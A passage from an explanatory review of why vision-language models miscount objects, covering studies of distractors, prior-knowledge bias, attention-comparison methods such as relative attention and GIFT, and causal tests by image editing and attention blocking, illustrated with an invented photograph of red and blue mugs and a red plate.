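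The probe and the retraining on simple shapes also used pictures without distractors. Adding stars to a picture of three circles doesn't change the correct answer, so a faulty link between "three" and the digit 3 would cause the same errors with or without the stars. Since models make additional errors when distractors are present, the distractors must also change something before the output layer.

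Che and colleagues object to the probes themselves, because in simple synthetic pictures a probe can recover the number with over 99 per cent accuracy before the language model has processed anything. One reason is that averaging all the visual tokens, including the background, means that each added circle moves the average a little further from "background" and towards "circle". A probe can recover the number from that average even if the model has not counted anything. When Che and colleagues removed this cue by averaging only the tokens that covered objects, a probe for number did poorly until layers 15–23. The objection applies less to the final vector, because it belongs to a single text token. But the probe might still be detecting something simpler than a count, such as the total area of the shapes.

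### Counting stones on a Go board

Pang and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts. They trained a small vision-language model from scratch to count the black stones on a Go board, and added varying numbers of white stones so that the total did not reveal the number of black ones. Each stone was the size of one image patch, so the model did not have to combine patches into objects. The model was trained to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training boards had no more than 49 black stones.

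The model counted perfectly on boards with up to 49 black stones. With 50 or more, its accuracy fell to zero, although it could still count 75 characters in a text. Its wrong answers were often 49, the largest number it had learned to give for an image, or a small number such as 5 or 6.

To check whether the model still recognised the stones, the researchers trained a probe to decide whether each visual token contained a black stone, and then added up its decisions:

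$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{L}f_{\text{probe}}(z_i)$$

Here *z_i* is the vector for visual token *i*, *L* is the number of visual tokens, and *f* is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 if not. The total was correct even for boards with 120 black stones. The model had therefore selected the right objects and kept them apart. But the researchers did the adding, so the correct total doesn't show that the model itself had a count.

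Another test provides some evidence that the model had a sense of quantity. Pang and colleagues trained a version of it to judge whether a board and a text contained the same number of items, using boards with up to 49 black stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70 per cent of the time for much of the range, where guessing would score 50 per cent. They conclude that the model could sense quantity but could not turn that into the right number.

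The researchers also tested whether individual stones affected the count by blocking attention to between one and five black stones on boards that the model counted perfectly. When they blocked up to three stones, the answer almost always fell by exactly the number blocked. With five, it did so about three quarters of the time. Each stone therefore added one to the count. Pang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the failure occurs in decoding, since the model takes in every stone. However, they ran this test only on boards that the model could already count, so the case for a decoding failure on larger boards depends on the other experiments.

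The masking result also suggests that the count should rise by one if a model treated a distractor as a referent, for example if the vector for a white stone came to resemble that of a black one. Pang and colleagues did not test this, but Song and colleagues saw a similar rise when they steered a blue cross into a count.

They also tested Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards, with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy began to fall above about five stones and was close to zero by 15. The sum of the probe's decisions stayed within 0.1 of the true number on average, so this model also had accurate information about each stone. The comparison and masking tests used only the small model, so the 32B model's errors could have come from either adding up the stones or stating the number.

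### Comparing the evidence

| Study | Pictures in the main tests | Where it places the fault | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alghisi and colleagues | One to nine identical shapes | The output layer | Why distractors cause further errors |
| Pang and colleagues | Black and white stones | Turning a quantity into a number | Whether large models add up the stones correctly |
| Che and colleagues | One to ten dots | Overlapping internal states for larger numbers | How the model leaves out distractors |

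The studies agree that the vision encoder usually supplies enough information for simple pictures, and that errors arise later. Pang and colleagues argue that the model's sense of quantity remains intact, while Che and colleagues find that it becomes imprecise above about four. Both could be right, because a model can hold accurate information about every object and still form only a rough total.

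None of these studies' main tests made the selecting stage difficult. Dots and identical shapes require no selection, and black stones are easy to tell from white ones. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their boards do not cover tasks such as counting red apples among green ones. Their conclusion that recognition is not the problem should therefore not be extended to counting red mugs among blue mugs and a red plate.

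The small model's decoding failure is also unlikely to explain a miscount of three mugs, because it appeared only for quantities that the model had never seen in an image. A widely used vision-language model will have seen many pictures of three and four objects, and even Qwen3-VL-32B counted small numbers of stones well. For a count as low as three, a selection error is more plausible than these studies alone would suggest.

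### Answers from prior knowledge

A model could also answer without counting. If mugs often come in sets of four, it might recognise a set of mugs and answer 4, whether or not there is a plate on the table.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by changing one detail in pictures of familiar things. They gave birds a third leg, added a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo and removed a piece from a chessboard set up for the start of a game. They asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five main models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

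All five models were right every time on the original pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of their answers matched what prior knowledge would suggest, such as two legs for a bird. The 17 per cent figure includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would score 50 per cent. Average accuracy on the six counting tasks alone was 11 per cent, and on counting animals' legs it was 2 per cent.

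The perfect scores on the original pictures don't show that a model can count, and other counting tests can have the same problem. A model that says every bird has two legs will be right about nearly every photograph of a bird without counting the legs. To distinguish counting from recall, a test needs pictures in which the usual answer is wrong.

Vo and colleagues then removed the background, or changed it so that the subject was harder to recognise. This had a large effect:

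| Type of answer | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17% | 38% |
| Matches prior knowledge | 76% | 35% |
| Other error | 7% | 27% |

The surroundings encouraged the usual answer, even though they were not among the things to be counted. But of the answers that no longer matched prior knowledge, only about half were correct, and the rest were other errors. So the models often could not count the details even when they did not give the usual answer, a problem that prior knowledge had hidden. Some of the improvement may also have come from cropping itself, which can make the relevant part of a picture larger and easier to see.

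Other results support the explanation that the models answer from prior knowledge. Writing the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. A linear probe on vision encoders counted the legs with 95 per cent accuracy, so information about the extra leg was present but, as in the studies of dots and stones, did not determine the answer. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image helped very little.

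GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models that Vo and colleagues tested, had similar difficulties. Grok-4 was right 18 per cent of the time. Letting o4-mini crop and zoom into pictures raised its accuracy only from 23 to 25 per cent, partly because it used these tools on fewer than a third of the questions. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which their developers had trained specifically to count, averaged 36 per cent accuracy. All these models, and those in the other counting studies, date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

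Prior knowledge and distraction should produce different errors. If a model answers 4 because mugs come in fours, adding a second red plate should leave the answer at 4. If it counts red plates as mugs, the answer should rise to 5.

The two explanations are harder to separate when the expectation comes from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The grids were new, so the models could not have memorised them. When asked about the exceptional cell, the models gave the correct number in only 22 per cent of their answers, and in 43 per cent they gave the number that would have continued the pattern. The models had used the neighbouring cells, which were distractors, to predict what the cell should contain, rather than adding their contents to the count. A model could make the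 same mistake with a photograph of shelves that all hold four red mugs except one, which holds three, and answer 4 for that shelf.

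## Finding evidence by comparing questions

An attention map for a wrong count shows everything the model attends to, including sinks and salient regions that would be bright for any question. A researcher can filter out much of this by comparing maps of the same photograph for two different questions and keeping only the attention that changes. If the window is at least as bright when the model describes the picture as when it counts red mugs, its brightness is no reason to link it to the count.

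### Relative attention

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, introduced a widely used version of this comparison, which they call relative attention. It works as follows:

1. Ask the question and record the attention on every visual token from the position that produces the first token of the answer.
2. Average the heads within each layer.
3. In models that compress the image patches into a smaller set of visual tokens, use the compressing module's own attention weights to trace each visual token back to the patches. LLaVA-1.5 does not need this step, because each of its visual tokens corresponds to one patch.
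4. Repeat the process with the same image and the instruction "Write a general description of the image."
5. Divide the first map by the second, patch by patch.

In symbols, the relative attention on patch *j* is

$$R_j=\frac{A_j(x,q)}{A_j(x,q')}$$

where *x* is the image, *q* is the question and *q′* is the general instruction. A patch that receives the same attention both times scores 1, however bright it is.

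Zhang and colleagues used the method to find out why models struggle with small details. They tested four models on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, with a box around each answer. LLaVA-1.5 was right 51 per cent of the time when the box covered at least 5 per cent of the image, and 39 per cent when it covered less than 0.5 per cent. The model might have failed to find the small text, or found it but been unable to read it.

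To decide between these explanations, they added up the relative attention inside the correct box and divided it by the average for all boxes of the same size in the image. This ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all four models, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so the models tended to attend to the right place even when they failed. Giving LLaVA-1.5 an enlarged crop of the correct box along with the full image raised its accuracy on the smallest text to 70 per cent, which also suggests that it had trouble reading the text.

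The researchers then used relative attention to choose the crop. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8 to 55.2 per cent, while crops chosen with three separate vision tools raised it to no more than 49.4. On the high-resolution images of V*, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 62.3 per cent. Much of that gain came from computing the map one block of the image at a time; without this step, accuracy reached only 47.6 per cent.

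These results show that relative attention often finds a useful region, but not how much the division contributed. Another method by Zhang and colleagues needs no second prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the model's confidence in its answer. With the resulting crops, LLaVA-1.5 scored 56.1 per cent on TextVQA, slightly more than with relative attention.

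*Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) masks parts of the image by contrasting attention maps. This raised accuracy on V* by 27.8 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but by only 8.9 for the newer, stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Zhang and colleagues found that cropping helped little with questions about counting and relations, because the crop covers only one region. A crop of the mug photograph might contain two of the three red mugs. Since the model also receives the full image, it would see those two mugs twice, which could cause a new counting error.

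### Relative attention in the mug photograph

The table applies the method to the mug photograph. Its shares of the attention on the image are invented, and each group of objects counts as a single patch for simplicity.

| Region | "How many red mugs are there?" | "Describe the image" | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mugs | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 | +0.15 |
| Blue mugs | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.6 | +0.09 |
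| Red plate | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.0 | +0.08 |
| Window | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.4 | −0.30 |
| Rest of the image | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

On the ordinary map for the counting question, the window is brighter than the plate. The window's ratio is only 0.4, because it receives much more attention when the model describes the image. The comparison therefore removes the effect of salience.

The plate, however, scores exactly as high as the red mugs, and the blue mugs score almost as high, because the question also increases attention to objects that partly match "red mug". Relative attention helps filter out regions that are bright whatever the question, but it does not distinguish referents from near matches.

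### Subtracting instead of dividing

Some researchers subtract the second map from the first. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Without Images*, did this to study Qwen3-VL models that they had trained to find small details without zooming in. They set negative differences to zero and calculated how much of the remaining attention fell inside a box *B* around the evidence:

$$D_j=\max\left(A_j(x,q)-A_j(x,q'),\,0\right)\qquad\qquad \text{coverage}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\in B}D_j}{\sum_j D_j}$$

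On TreeBench, a benchmark with boxes around the evidence for each question, training raised the 4B model's coverage from 23.6 to 27.4 per cent and its accuracy from 42.7 to 46.4 per cent. The 8B model improved by similar amounts. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) also found that its trained models had higher coverage of relative attention than the Qwen models they were based on. But even in the best model Cai and colleagues tested, about 70 per cent of the attention that increased with the question fell outside the box. This attention may have gone to near matches, to objects that helped the model find the evidence, or to places unrelated to the question.

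Division and subtraction can rank the same regions differently. In the mug example, the plate ties for first place by ratio but comes third by difference, because it started with less attention. If we divide each difference by the number of objects, the plate comes first again, at 0.08, compared with 0.05 per red mug and 0.045 per blue mug. A claim that the question directed attention "mostly to the red mugs" can therefore depend on which calculation we use.

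Each method also has its own weakness:

- Division exaggerates changes in dark patches. A piece of wall that goes from 0.001 to 0.004 has a ratio of 4, twice that of the red mugs, although it gained almost nothing.
- Subtraction is sensitive to how much attention the image receives as a whole. Suppose the image gets 0.10 of all attention during the description and 0.05 during the question. The red mugs then have a weight of 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 in the first case and 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 in the second, so the difference is zero even though their share of the attention on the image doubled. Rescaling both maps to the same total before subtracting avoids this.

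Coverage figures from the two methods are not comparable either. Suppose attention is spread evenly during the description, and the question doubles the share of attention on a box covering a tenth of the image, from 0.10 to 0.20. Subtraction gives a coverage of 100 per cent, because attention rose only inside the box. Division gives 20 per cent, because patches outside the box still have a ratio of about 0.9 and are nine times as numerous as those inside.

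### Choosing a closer comparison

A request for a general description differs from "How many red mugs are there?" in its form, in the length of the answer and in not mentioning colour. "How many blue mugs are there?" changes only the colour, and "How many red plates are there?" changes only the kind of object.

With invented attention shares for these two questions, the ratios are as follows.

| Region | Red mugs question | Blue mugs question | Red plates question | Red mugs ÷ blue mugs | Red mugs ÷ red plates |
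|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mugs | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Blue mugs | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Red plate | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| Window | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rest of the image | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Comparing with the question about blue mugs removes the blue mugs, but the plate then has the highest ratio. Comparing with the question about red plates removes the plate, but the blue mugs then have the highest ratio. Only the red mugs have a ratio above 1 in both comparisons, so taking the lower of each region's two ratios leaves only the red mugs above 1.

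The attention formula explains this pattern. For a single head, the logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights is the difference between the two scores, plus a constant that is the same for every patch:

$$\ln\frac{A_j(x,q)}{A_j(x,q')}=(u-u')\cdot k_j+c$$

Here *u* and *u′* are the head's query vectors under the two questions, scaled as in the attention formula, and *k_j* is the key of patch *j*. Suppose again that the head represents "red mugs" as *r* + *m*, "blue mugs" as *b* + *m* and "red plates" as *r* + *p*. The two differences are

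$$(r+m)-(b+m)=r-b\qquad\qquad(r+m)-(r+p)=m-p$$

If two questions both mention a mug but only one says "red", "mug" cancels out and the comparison picks out red things, including a red plate. If both say "red" but only one mentions a mug, the comparison picks out mugs, including blue ones. Comparing two closely matched questions tests only the feature that differs between them, so a description with two features needs two comparisons.

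The calculation assumes that the keys are the same under both questions, which is true only when the image comes before the question. Otherwise the visual tokens change too, and the ratio combines both effects. The formula also applies to one head at a time, so a region may pass both comparisons on a map averaged across heads even if no single head has combined the two features.

### Following attention as the model reads the question

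Researchers can also make the comparison within a single question by tracking how attention changes from one word to the next. Qi, Shang and colleagues (2026) use this principle in their method GIFT, described in *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance*. Attention to an attention sink stays high throughout the question, while attention to a relevant object should rise when the model reaches a word that describes it.

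GIFT considers only content words, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. For each one, it takes the increase in attention since the previous token and ignores any decrease:

$$\Delta_{i,j}=\max(a_{i,j}-a_{i-1,j},\,0)$$

Here *a_ij* is the attention from question token *i* to visual token *j*. The method averages the increases over the content words and over the half of the heads with the largest total increase. For each model, it uses only the layer where attention shifts most. This was layer 11 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 18 in Qwen3-VL-8B for every sample of questions that Qi and colleagues tried from two quite different datasets.

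To test GIFT's map, the researchers asked questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" about 1,000 COCO photographs. They scored the map by dividing the share of it that fell inside the object's box by the box's share of the image. The average score was 11.9 for GIFT's map and 5.4 for a map that averaged attention over the whole question. The simpler map included words such as "is" and "the", so some of the improvement may have come from leaving these out. The researchers used only objects whose category appeared once in the photograph, so the test never required the method to distinguish between objects of the same kind, such as two mugs.

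GIFT can also find evidence that isn't mentioned in the question. For the question "What is the weather like in the image?", its map highlighted the sky and the background.

The method has a weakness that the test could not reveal, which appears when an image contains red mugs and a red plate. In the invented example below, the columns under the three words show shares of the attention on the image, and the last column averages the increases at "red" and "mugs".

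| Region | At "many" | At "red" | At "mugs" | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mugs | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Blue mugs | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Red plate | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Window | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rest of the image | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |

The window is correctly removed. The plate remains because attention to it rose at "red", before the model had read "mugs". That attention fell by 0.07 at the next word, which suggests that the head was shifting away from the plate, but the method discards decreases. Qi and colleagues discard them so that a decrease at one word doesn't cancel a meaningful increase at another. Here, including the decrease would have helped by reducing the plate's average from 0.05 to 0.015.

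### Starting from the named object

Another approach starts with the words that name the object. These words may be informative, since *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) found that naming an object in the question activated attention heads that stayed inactive under a general prompt.

*Look Twice* (Morini, Sarto and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to questions that require both an image and encyclopedia text. A grammar tool selects words from the question, such as "female butterfly" in "What color are the undersides of this female butterfly's wings?" The method averages the attention from those words to each visual token over all heads in the middle half of the layers. It then removes likely sinks, which it identifies by the same kind of spike that Kang and colleagues measured. Next, it draws a box centred on the weighted average position of the remaining attention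 and extending two standard deviations in each direction. The model then answers from the crop inside the box, which is labelled as important with special markers.

Removing the sinks made the boxes much more accurate. Morini and colleagues tested the boxes on COCO objects that filled a quarter to a half of the photograph. They counted a predicted box as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. Without the filter, only 8 per cent of the boxes were correct, because they covered nearly the whole image. With it, 44 per cent were correct. However, the filter ignored the three quarters of visual tokens with the highest sink scores, so it probably removed many that were not sinks. The objects were also much larger than a typical mug on a table.

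The crops themselves had a modest effect on the answers. On one set of encyclopedia questions, they raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 28.0 to 29.4 per cent, but a crop from the centre of the image gave 29.2 and a random crop gave 29.1. For the 7B model, the method's crops made no difference on the same questions, while centre and random crops slightly lowered accuracy. *Look Twice* reports much larger gains for the complete system, but most of these came from selecting sentences in the encyclopedia text. The method did better on V*, where it kept the full image and added the crop. Qwen3-VL-4B improved there from 70.2 to 78.5 per cent, although the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 73.8 to 72.3.

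Unlike relative attention and GIFT, this method does not compare the map with anything. In the invented example above, averaging the attention at "red" and "mugs" gives 0.36 for the window and 0.28 for the red mugs. The filter will remove the window if it is a sink, but if it is a salient region with ordinary vectors, it could remain the brightest part of the map.

### When naming an object leads to the wrong region

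The object named in a question does not always contain the answer. For "What is left of the bottle?", a crop around the bottle could leave out the plate, which is the answer. For "John James Audubon became famous for painting what?", the tool in *Look Twice* selects the painter's name. If the picture is a portrait of him, his face may help the model confirm who he is, but it will not show what he painted. For "What is green?", the tool finds no object, so the method uses the last token of the input instead. This fallback was needed for only 0.4 per cent of about 81,600 questions, but that figure does not show how often the tool selected the wrong phrase.

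Word order also affects attention maps. "How many red mugs are there?" and "How many mugs are red?" have the same answer, but in the second question the model processes "mugs" before "red", so attention from "mugs" cannot favour the red ones, even if the model goes on to count them correctly. A map built from that word would show blue mugs as brightly as red ones, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had confused them.

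A prompt can also mention objects that have nothing to do with the question. Suppose a user writes "I bought the plate in Rome. How many red mugs are there?" The word "plate" will probably increase the model's attention to the plate, and GIFT would include that increase in its map. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can highlight the wrong regions when much of the prompt is not about the image. On a set of 96 difficult questions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that contained invented content fell from 57.3 to 52.6 per cent when a language model, rather than a rule based on parts of speech, chose the words that need visual information. A comparison question can also help, because if the sentence about Rome appears in both prompts, its effect on the map should largely cancel out.

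When several objects match, a single box around them may also include what lies between them. If red mugs are at both ends of the table and the plate is in the middle, a box that covers the mugs will also contain the plate.

### A change in attention is not an effect on the answer

All these methods show which regions receive more attention because of the question or its words. Since the researcher changes only the question, the comparison can show that the question affects attention, but not that attention affects the answer. A ratio of 2.0 for the plate could occur whether the model counted the plate or examined it and left it out, so attention to the plate is still only correlated with the wrong count.

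Repeating the comparison over many photographs would not remove this difficulty. Even if the plate's ratio is usually higher when the model answers 4 than when it answers 3, the extra attention may not have caused the error. A plate that looks unusually like a mug could attract more attention and independently make the count harder.

Improved accuracy after cropping also does not show that the model used the cropped region when it first answered, because a larger view of the region can help even if the model had not used it before. To find out whether the plate contributed to the answer 4, a researcher has to change the plate or prevent the model from using it, much as *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* disabled heads to test how a model locates objects.

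## Testing evidence by changing the image or blocking attention

To test directly whether the plate contributed to the answer 4, a researcher can remove it from the photograph and ask the question again. The model should now answer 3 if it had counted the plate, and still answer 4 if it had only attended to the plate without counting it.

### Removing one object at a time

Removing a red mug from the image is a useful first check. The correct answer falls from 3 to 2, so a model that answered 4 because it counted one extra object should now answer 3. If it still answers 4, it may not be counting the mugs at all.

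The table shows what several explanations of the error predict. In the fourth row, each distractor adds 0.37 to the count, as in the earlier example of partial matches.

| Why the model answers 4 | One red mug removed | Plate removed | One blue mug removed | Plate and both blue mugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It counts the plate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| It counts one of the blue mugs | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 |
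| It counts one red mug twice | 2 or 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each distractor adds a fraction | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It expects mugs to come in fours | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the result depends on which mug the researcher removes. Removing only the plate leaves the answer at 4 in four of the five rows, even though the plate contributed to the answer in one of them. Removing all the distractors together helps distinguish that row from the other three. Six objects give 63 possible sets to remove, but removing each object alone and then all the distractors together would usually be enough.

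An answer can also stay the same while the model becomes less sure of it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures such shifts with the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after an edit:

$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left|p_k-p'_k\right|$$

The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no possible answers. Suppose that removing one blue mug lowers the probability of "4" from 0.60 to 0.45 and raises that of "3" from 0.30 to 0.45. The distance is 0.15, so the mug had some effect even if the model still answers "4".

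Redundant evidence can hide an effect completely. Suppose a note on the table reads "4 mugs", and the model would answer 4 either by reading the note or by counting the plate as a mug. The answer stays at 4 unless both the note and the plate are removed. Removing both and then putting one back can also test whether each source is sufficient alone.

An object's importance also depends on the model's task. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes each object in turn and measures how much the meaning of the model's scene description changes. By that measure, the bright window might be the most important object in the mug photograph, even if removing it didn't change the count.

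### Edits that change more than the object

Older studies often blacked out or blurred an object, but the black or blurred patch can itself change the model's answer. *What Do They See?* (2026), which tests driving models, instead uses inpainting, in which an image generator replaces the object with plausible background. This makes the edited picture more like the model's training images.

Erasing only the area inside an object's outline can leave its shadow or reflection behind. If the plate's reflection stays in the window, the model could still count a plate. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) discusses an editing tool that can remove shadows, reflections and glare along with the object. The researchers also checked the edited images for any remaining traces of this kind.

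Image editors can leave in objects they were supposed to remove or add new ones by accident, and both mistakes matter a great deal for counting. *ABACUS* (2026), a benchmark for editing tools, checks for both. If an editor removed the plate but added a fourth mug, the answer would stay at 4, and a researcher who didn't inspect the picture would conclude that the plate had no effect.

Changing the number of things in an image cleanly seems to be harder than changing their colour. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), the edited counting images showed animals with a different number of legs, and only 110 of 302 (36.4 per cent) were acceptable, compared with 88.9 per cent of the colour edits. Recolouring the plate green may therefore be a safer edit than removing it. If the model counted the plate because it was red, the answer should fall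 to 3.

*Counterfactual Tests* describes a large-scale check on image edits. An editing model removed one object from each of thousands of photographs, and automatic filters rejected a picture if more than 20 per cent of its pixels had changed or if less than half of the changed area matched the object. Only 35.5 per cent of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1 per cent from the other passed. When the researchers inspected 141 random examples, the edit and its description were correct in 88 per cent. A single change in a model's answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence unless someone has looked at the edited picture.

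As a control, the study also ran photographs through the same editor with an instruction to preserve everything. Removing an object shifted the answers more than this control did, so the shifts did not come only from the editor's general effect on images. But the control does not show what happens when the editor has to fill the space left by a removed object.

To estimate how much of the effect comes from the editing itself, a researcher can remove a patch of bare table the same size as the plate. The size matters because a larger edit changes more visual tokens. Suppose that removing the plate lowers the probability of "4" from 0.60 to 0.15, and removing and refilling the patch of table lowers it to 0.55. The drops in log-probability are 1.39 and 0.09, so about 1.30 of the first drop is due to the plate's absence. If editing the table had lowered the probability to 0.20, most of the apparent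 effect would have come from the editing. Bare table is easy to fill convincingly, so removing an irrelevant object of similar size might be a better control. *Counterfactual Tests* makes a related comparison between removing objects linked to the question and removing objects that should be irrelevant to it.

### Blocking attention to the image

In attention blocking, the researcher sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that some tokens cannot take information directly from others, and checks what the model can no longer do. The photograph stays unchanged, which avoids the problems of image editing, but information can still reach the answer through connections that were not blocked.

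Gupta and colleagues studied this problem with a task called Fruit-Math. The model receives a photograph of one of 11 kinds of fruit and an arithmetic puzzle in text. It must name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, using a fixed format: "The fruit in the image is …" and "The answer to the math puzzle is …". Because the puzzle is unrelated to the photograph, the researchers know which part of the input each answer needs.

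The model's attention to the image peaked when it wrote the name of the fruit, and its attention to the puzzle peaked when it wrote the number. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too. Attention to the image was lower during the words "The fruit in the image is", even though those words refer to the image. The model can copy them from the instruction without identifying the fruit.

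The researchers then blocked attention to the image in two ways:

- Lazy blocking stops only the position that produces the current word from attending to the image. Earlier tokens, such as "fruit" and "is", may already have taken in information about the image and can pass it on.
- Total blocking also stops every token between the image and the current position from attending to it, which closes these indirect routes.

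The table shows the percentage of responses with the correct fruit.

| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, at the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

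Blocking attention to the image at the fruit's name lowered accuracy in every model, while blocking it during the words before the name did not. The models therefore relied on the image at the point where their attention to it peaked. In the two 7B models, accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher under lazy blocking than under total blocking, which suggests that much of the information had arrived through earlier tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues also used a form of lazy blocking when they cut only the answer position's attention to the image, and it had no effect on accuracy.

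The small rises in the last row are probably not a benefit of blocking, because accuracy rose by similar amounts when the researchers blocked parts of the input that contain no information about which fruit is shown, such as the start marker. In the two models with detailed results, about 94 per cent of responses answered the fruit question without any blocking, and nearly 100 per cent did when the researchers blocked those parts.

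### What a model does without the image

Accuracy stayed above zero even under total blocking, which leaves the position that names the fruit with no information about the picture. Gupta and colleagues examined the responses and found several reasons for the correct answers.

Some models guessed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for about 62 per cent of the pictures, although only 8 per cent showed bananas. Two thirds of its remaining correct answers were for pictures of apples or bananas, so much of its 15 per cent accuracy may have come from guessing common fruits. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B often answered with a noun from the puzzle instead, as in "The fruit in the image is cats."

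The Qwen models sometimes answered that there was no relevant picture. They could also recover from a wrong answer, because the researchers blocked the image only while the model was naming the fruit. One response described the fruit as "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", which counted as correct.

A similar guess could mislead a researcher in the mug example. If the model answers 4 both before and after the researcher blocks the whole image, it may have counted the plate the first time and guessed from prior knowledge the second time. The unchanged answer would not show that the model had ignored the image when it was not blocked. To help determine whether the model had used the image, the researcher could measure changes in the probability of "4" or repeat the test on photographs with different numbers of mugs.

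The researchers also increased attention in a task where a photograph and its caption disagreed about how two objects were arranged, and the model had to state both versions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mainly to the caption even while describing the arrangement in the photograph, and it got both versions right in only 21.3 per cent of cases. The researchers multiplied its attention to the photograph by about 11 at the first word of the photograph's version, and did the same for the caption at the first word of the caption's version. This raised accuracy to 49.8 per cent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already attended to the source it was describing, the same method raised accuracy only from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent.

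Timing was important, as increasing attention to the photograph throughout the response lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B to 8.6 per cent and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 16.1 per cent. The method also increases attention to every visual token by the same factor, so it would increase attention to the red plate as much as to the red mugs.

### Blocking a single object

To test the plate, a researcher would block only the visual tokens that cover it. Pang and colleagues did this with stones on a Go board, where each stone filled exactly one patch. This is harder with a plate in a photograph, which is less neatly separated from its surroundings.

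Information about the plate can still reach the answer in two ways when the text is blocked from attending to the plate's tokens. The vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the tokens beside the plate may describe part of it. Inside the language model, visual tokens that come later in the sequence can also attend to the plate. Attention from these later tokens must also be blocked, but this doesn't undo the mixing in the encoder. If removing the plate from the photograph changes the answer to 3 but blocking its tokens does not, a likely explanation is that neighbouring tokens still carry information about the plate.

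Blocking can also change how much attention other objects receive. Many researchers block attention the way a causal mask does, so the remaining weights still add up to 1, and blocking the plate raises the weights of the red and blue mugs. A change in the answer could come from this extra attention or from the loss of the plate. Blocking the same number of tokens on bare table is also a useful control here, although it redistributes less attention if the table receives little.

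### After image content has passed into text

A model that writes a reasoning trace before its final answer can describe the image in that trace. If the trace for the mug photograph is "The red items are a mug, a mug, a mug and a plate", the model can reach 4 from the text alone. Blocking attention to the plate in the image while the model generates the final number would then have no effect, even though the plate caused the error.

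In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested when models need to attend to the image, mainly using Qwen2.5-VL-32B. One task asked how many of six or seven objects had a given colour. When the model answered immediately, blocking attention from the question to the image in the earlier layers lowered accuracy, but blocking it from the answer positions caused no observed loss. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking attention to the image from the start of the response lowered accuracy. The loss was about a third smaller if blocking began after 32 tokens, and small if it began after 64.

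The number of tokens mattered less than what the text contained. Adding a description of every object, without giving the count, removed the loss. A description that left out the colours did not remove it, because the model needed the colours to answer.

The researchers then applied the test to text the model generated itself, in another task where it had to count the objects of one colour in a quarter of the picture. Accuracy fell when they blocked the image just before the model began to state the relevant colours, but they observed no loss when they blocked it after the text contained enough information to answer.

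They also replaced the stored vectors for the image with those from a picture in which they had recoloured some objects to change the correct count. This moved the model's answers towards the new count when done before the model had stated the colours, but not afterwards. The result is stronger evidence than blocking attention alone, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to favour the new count.

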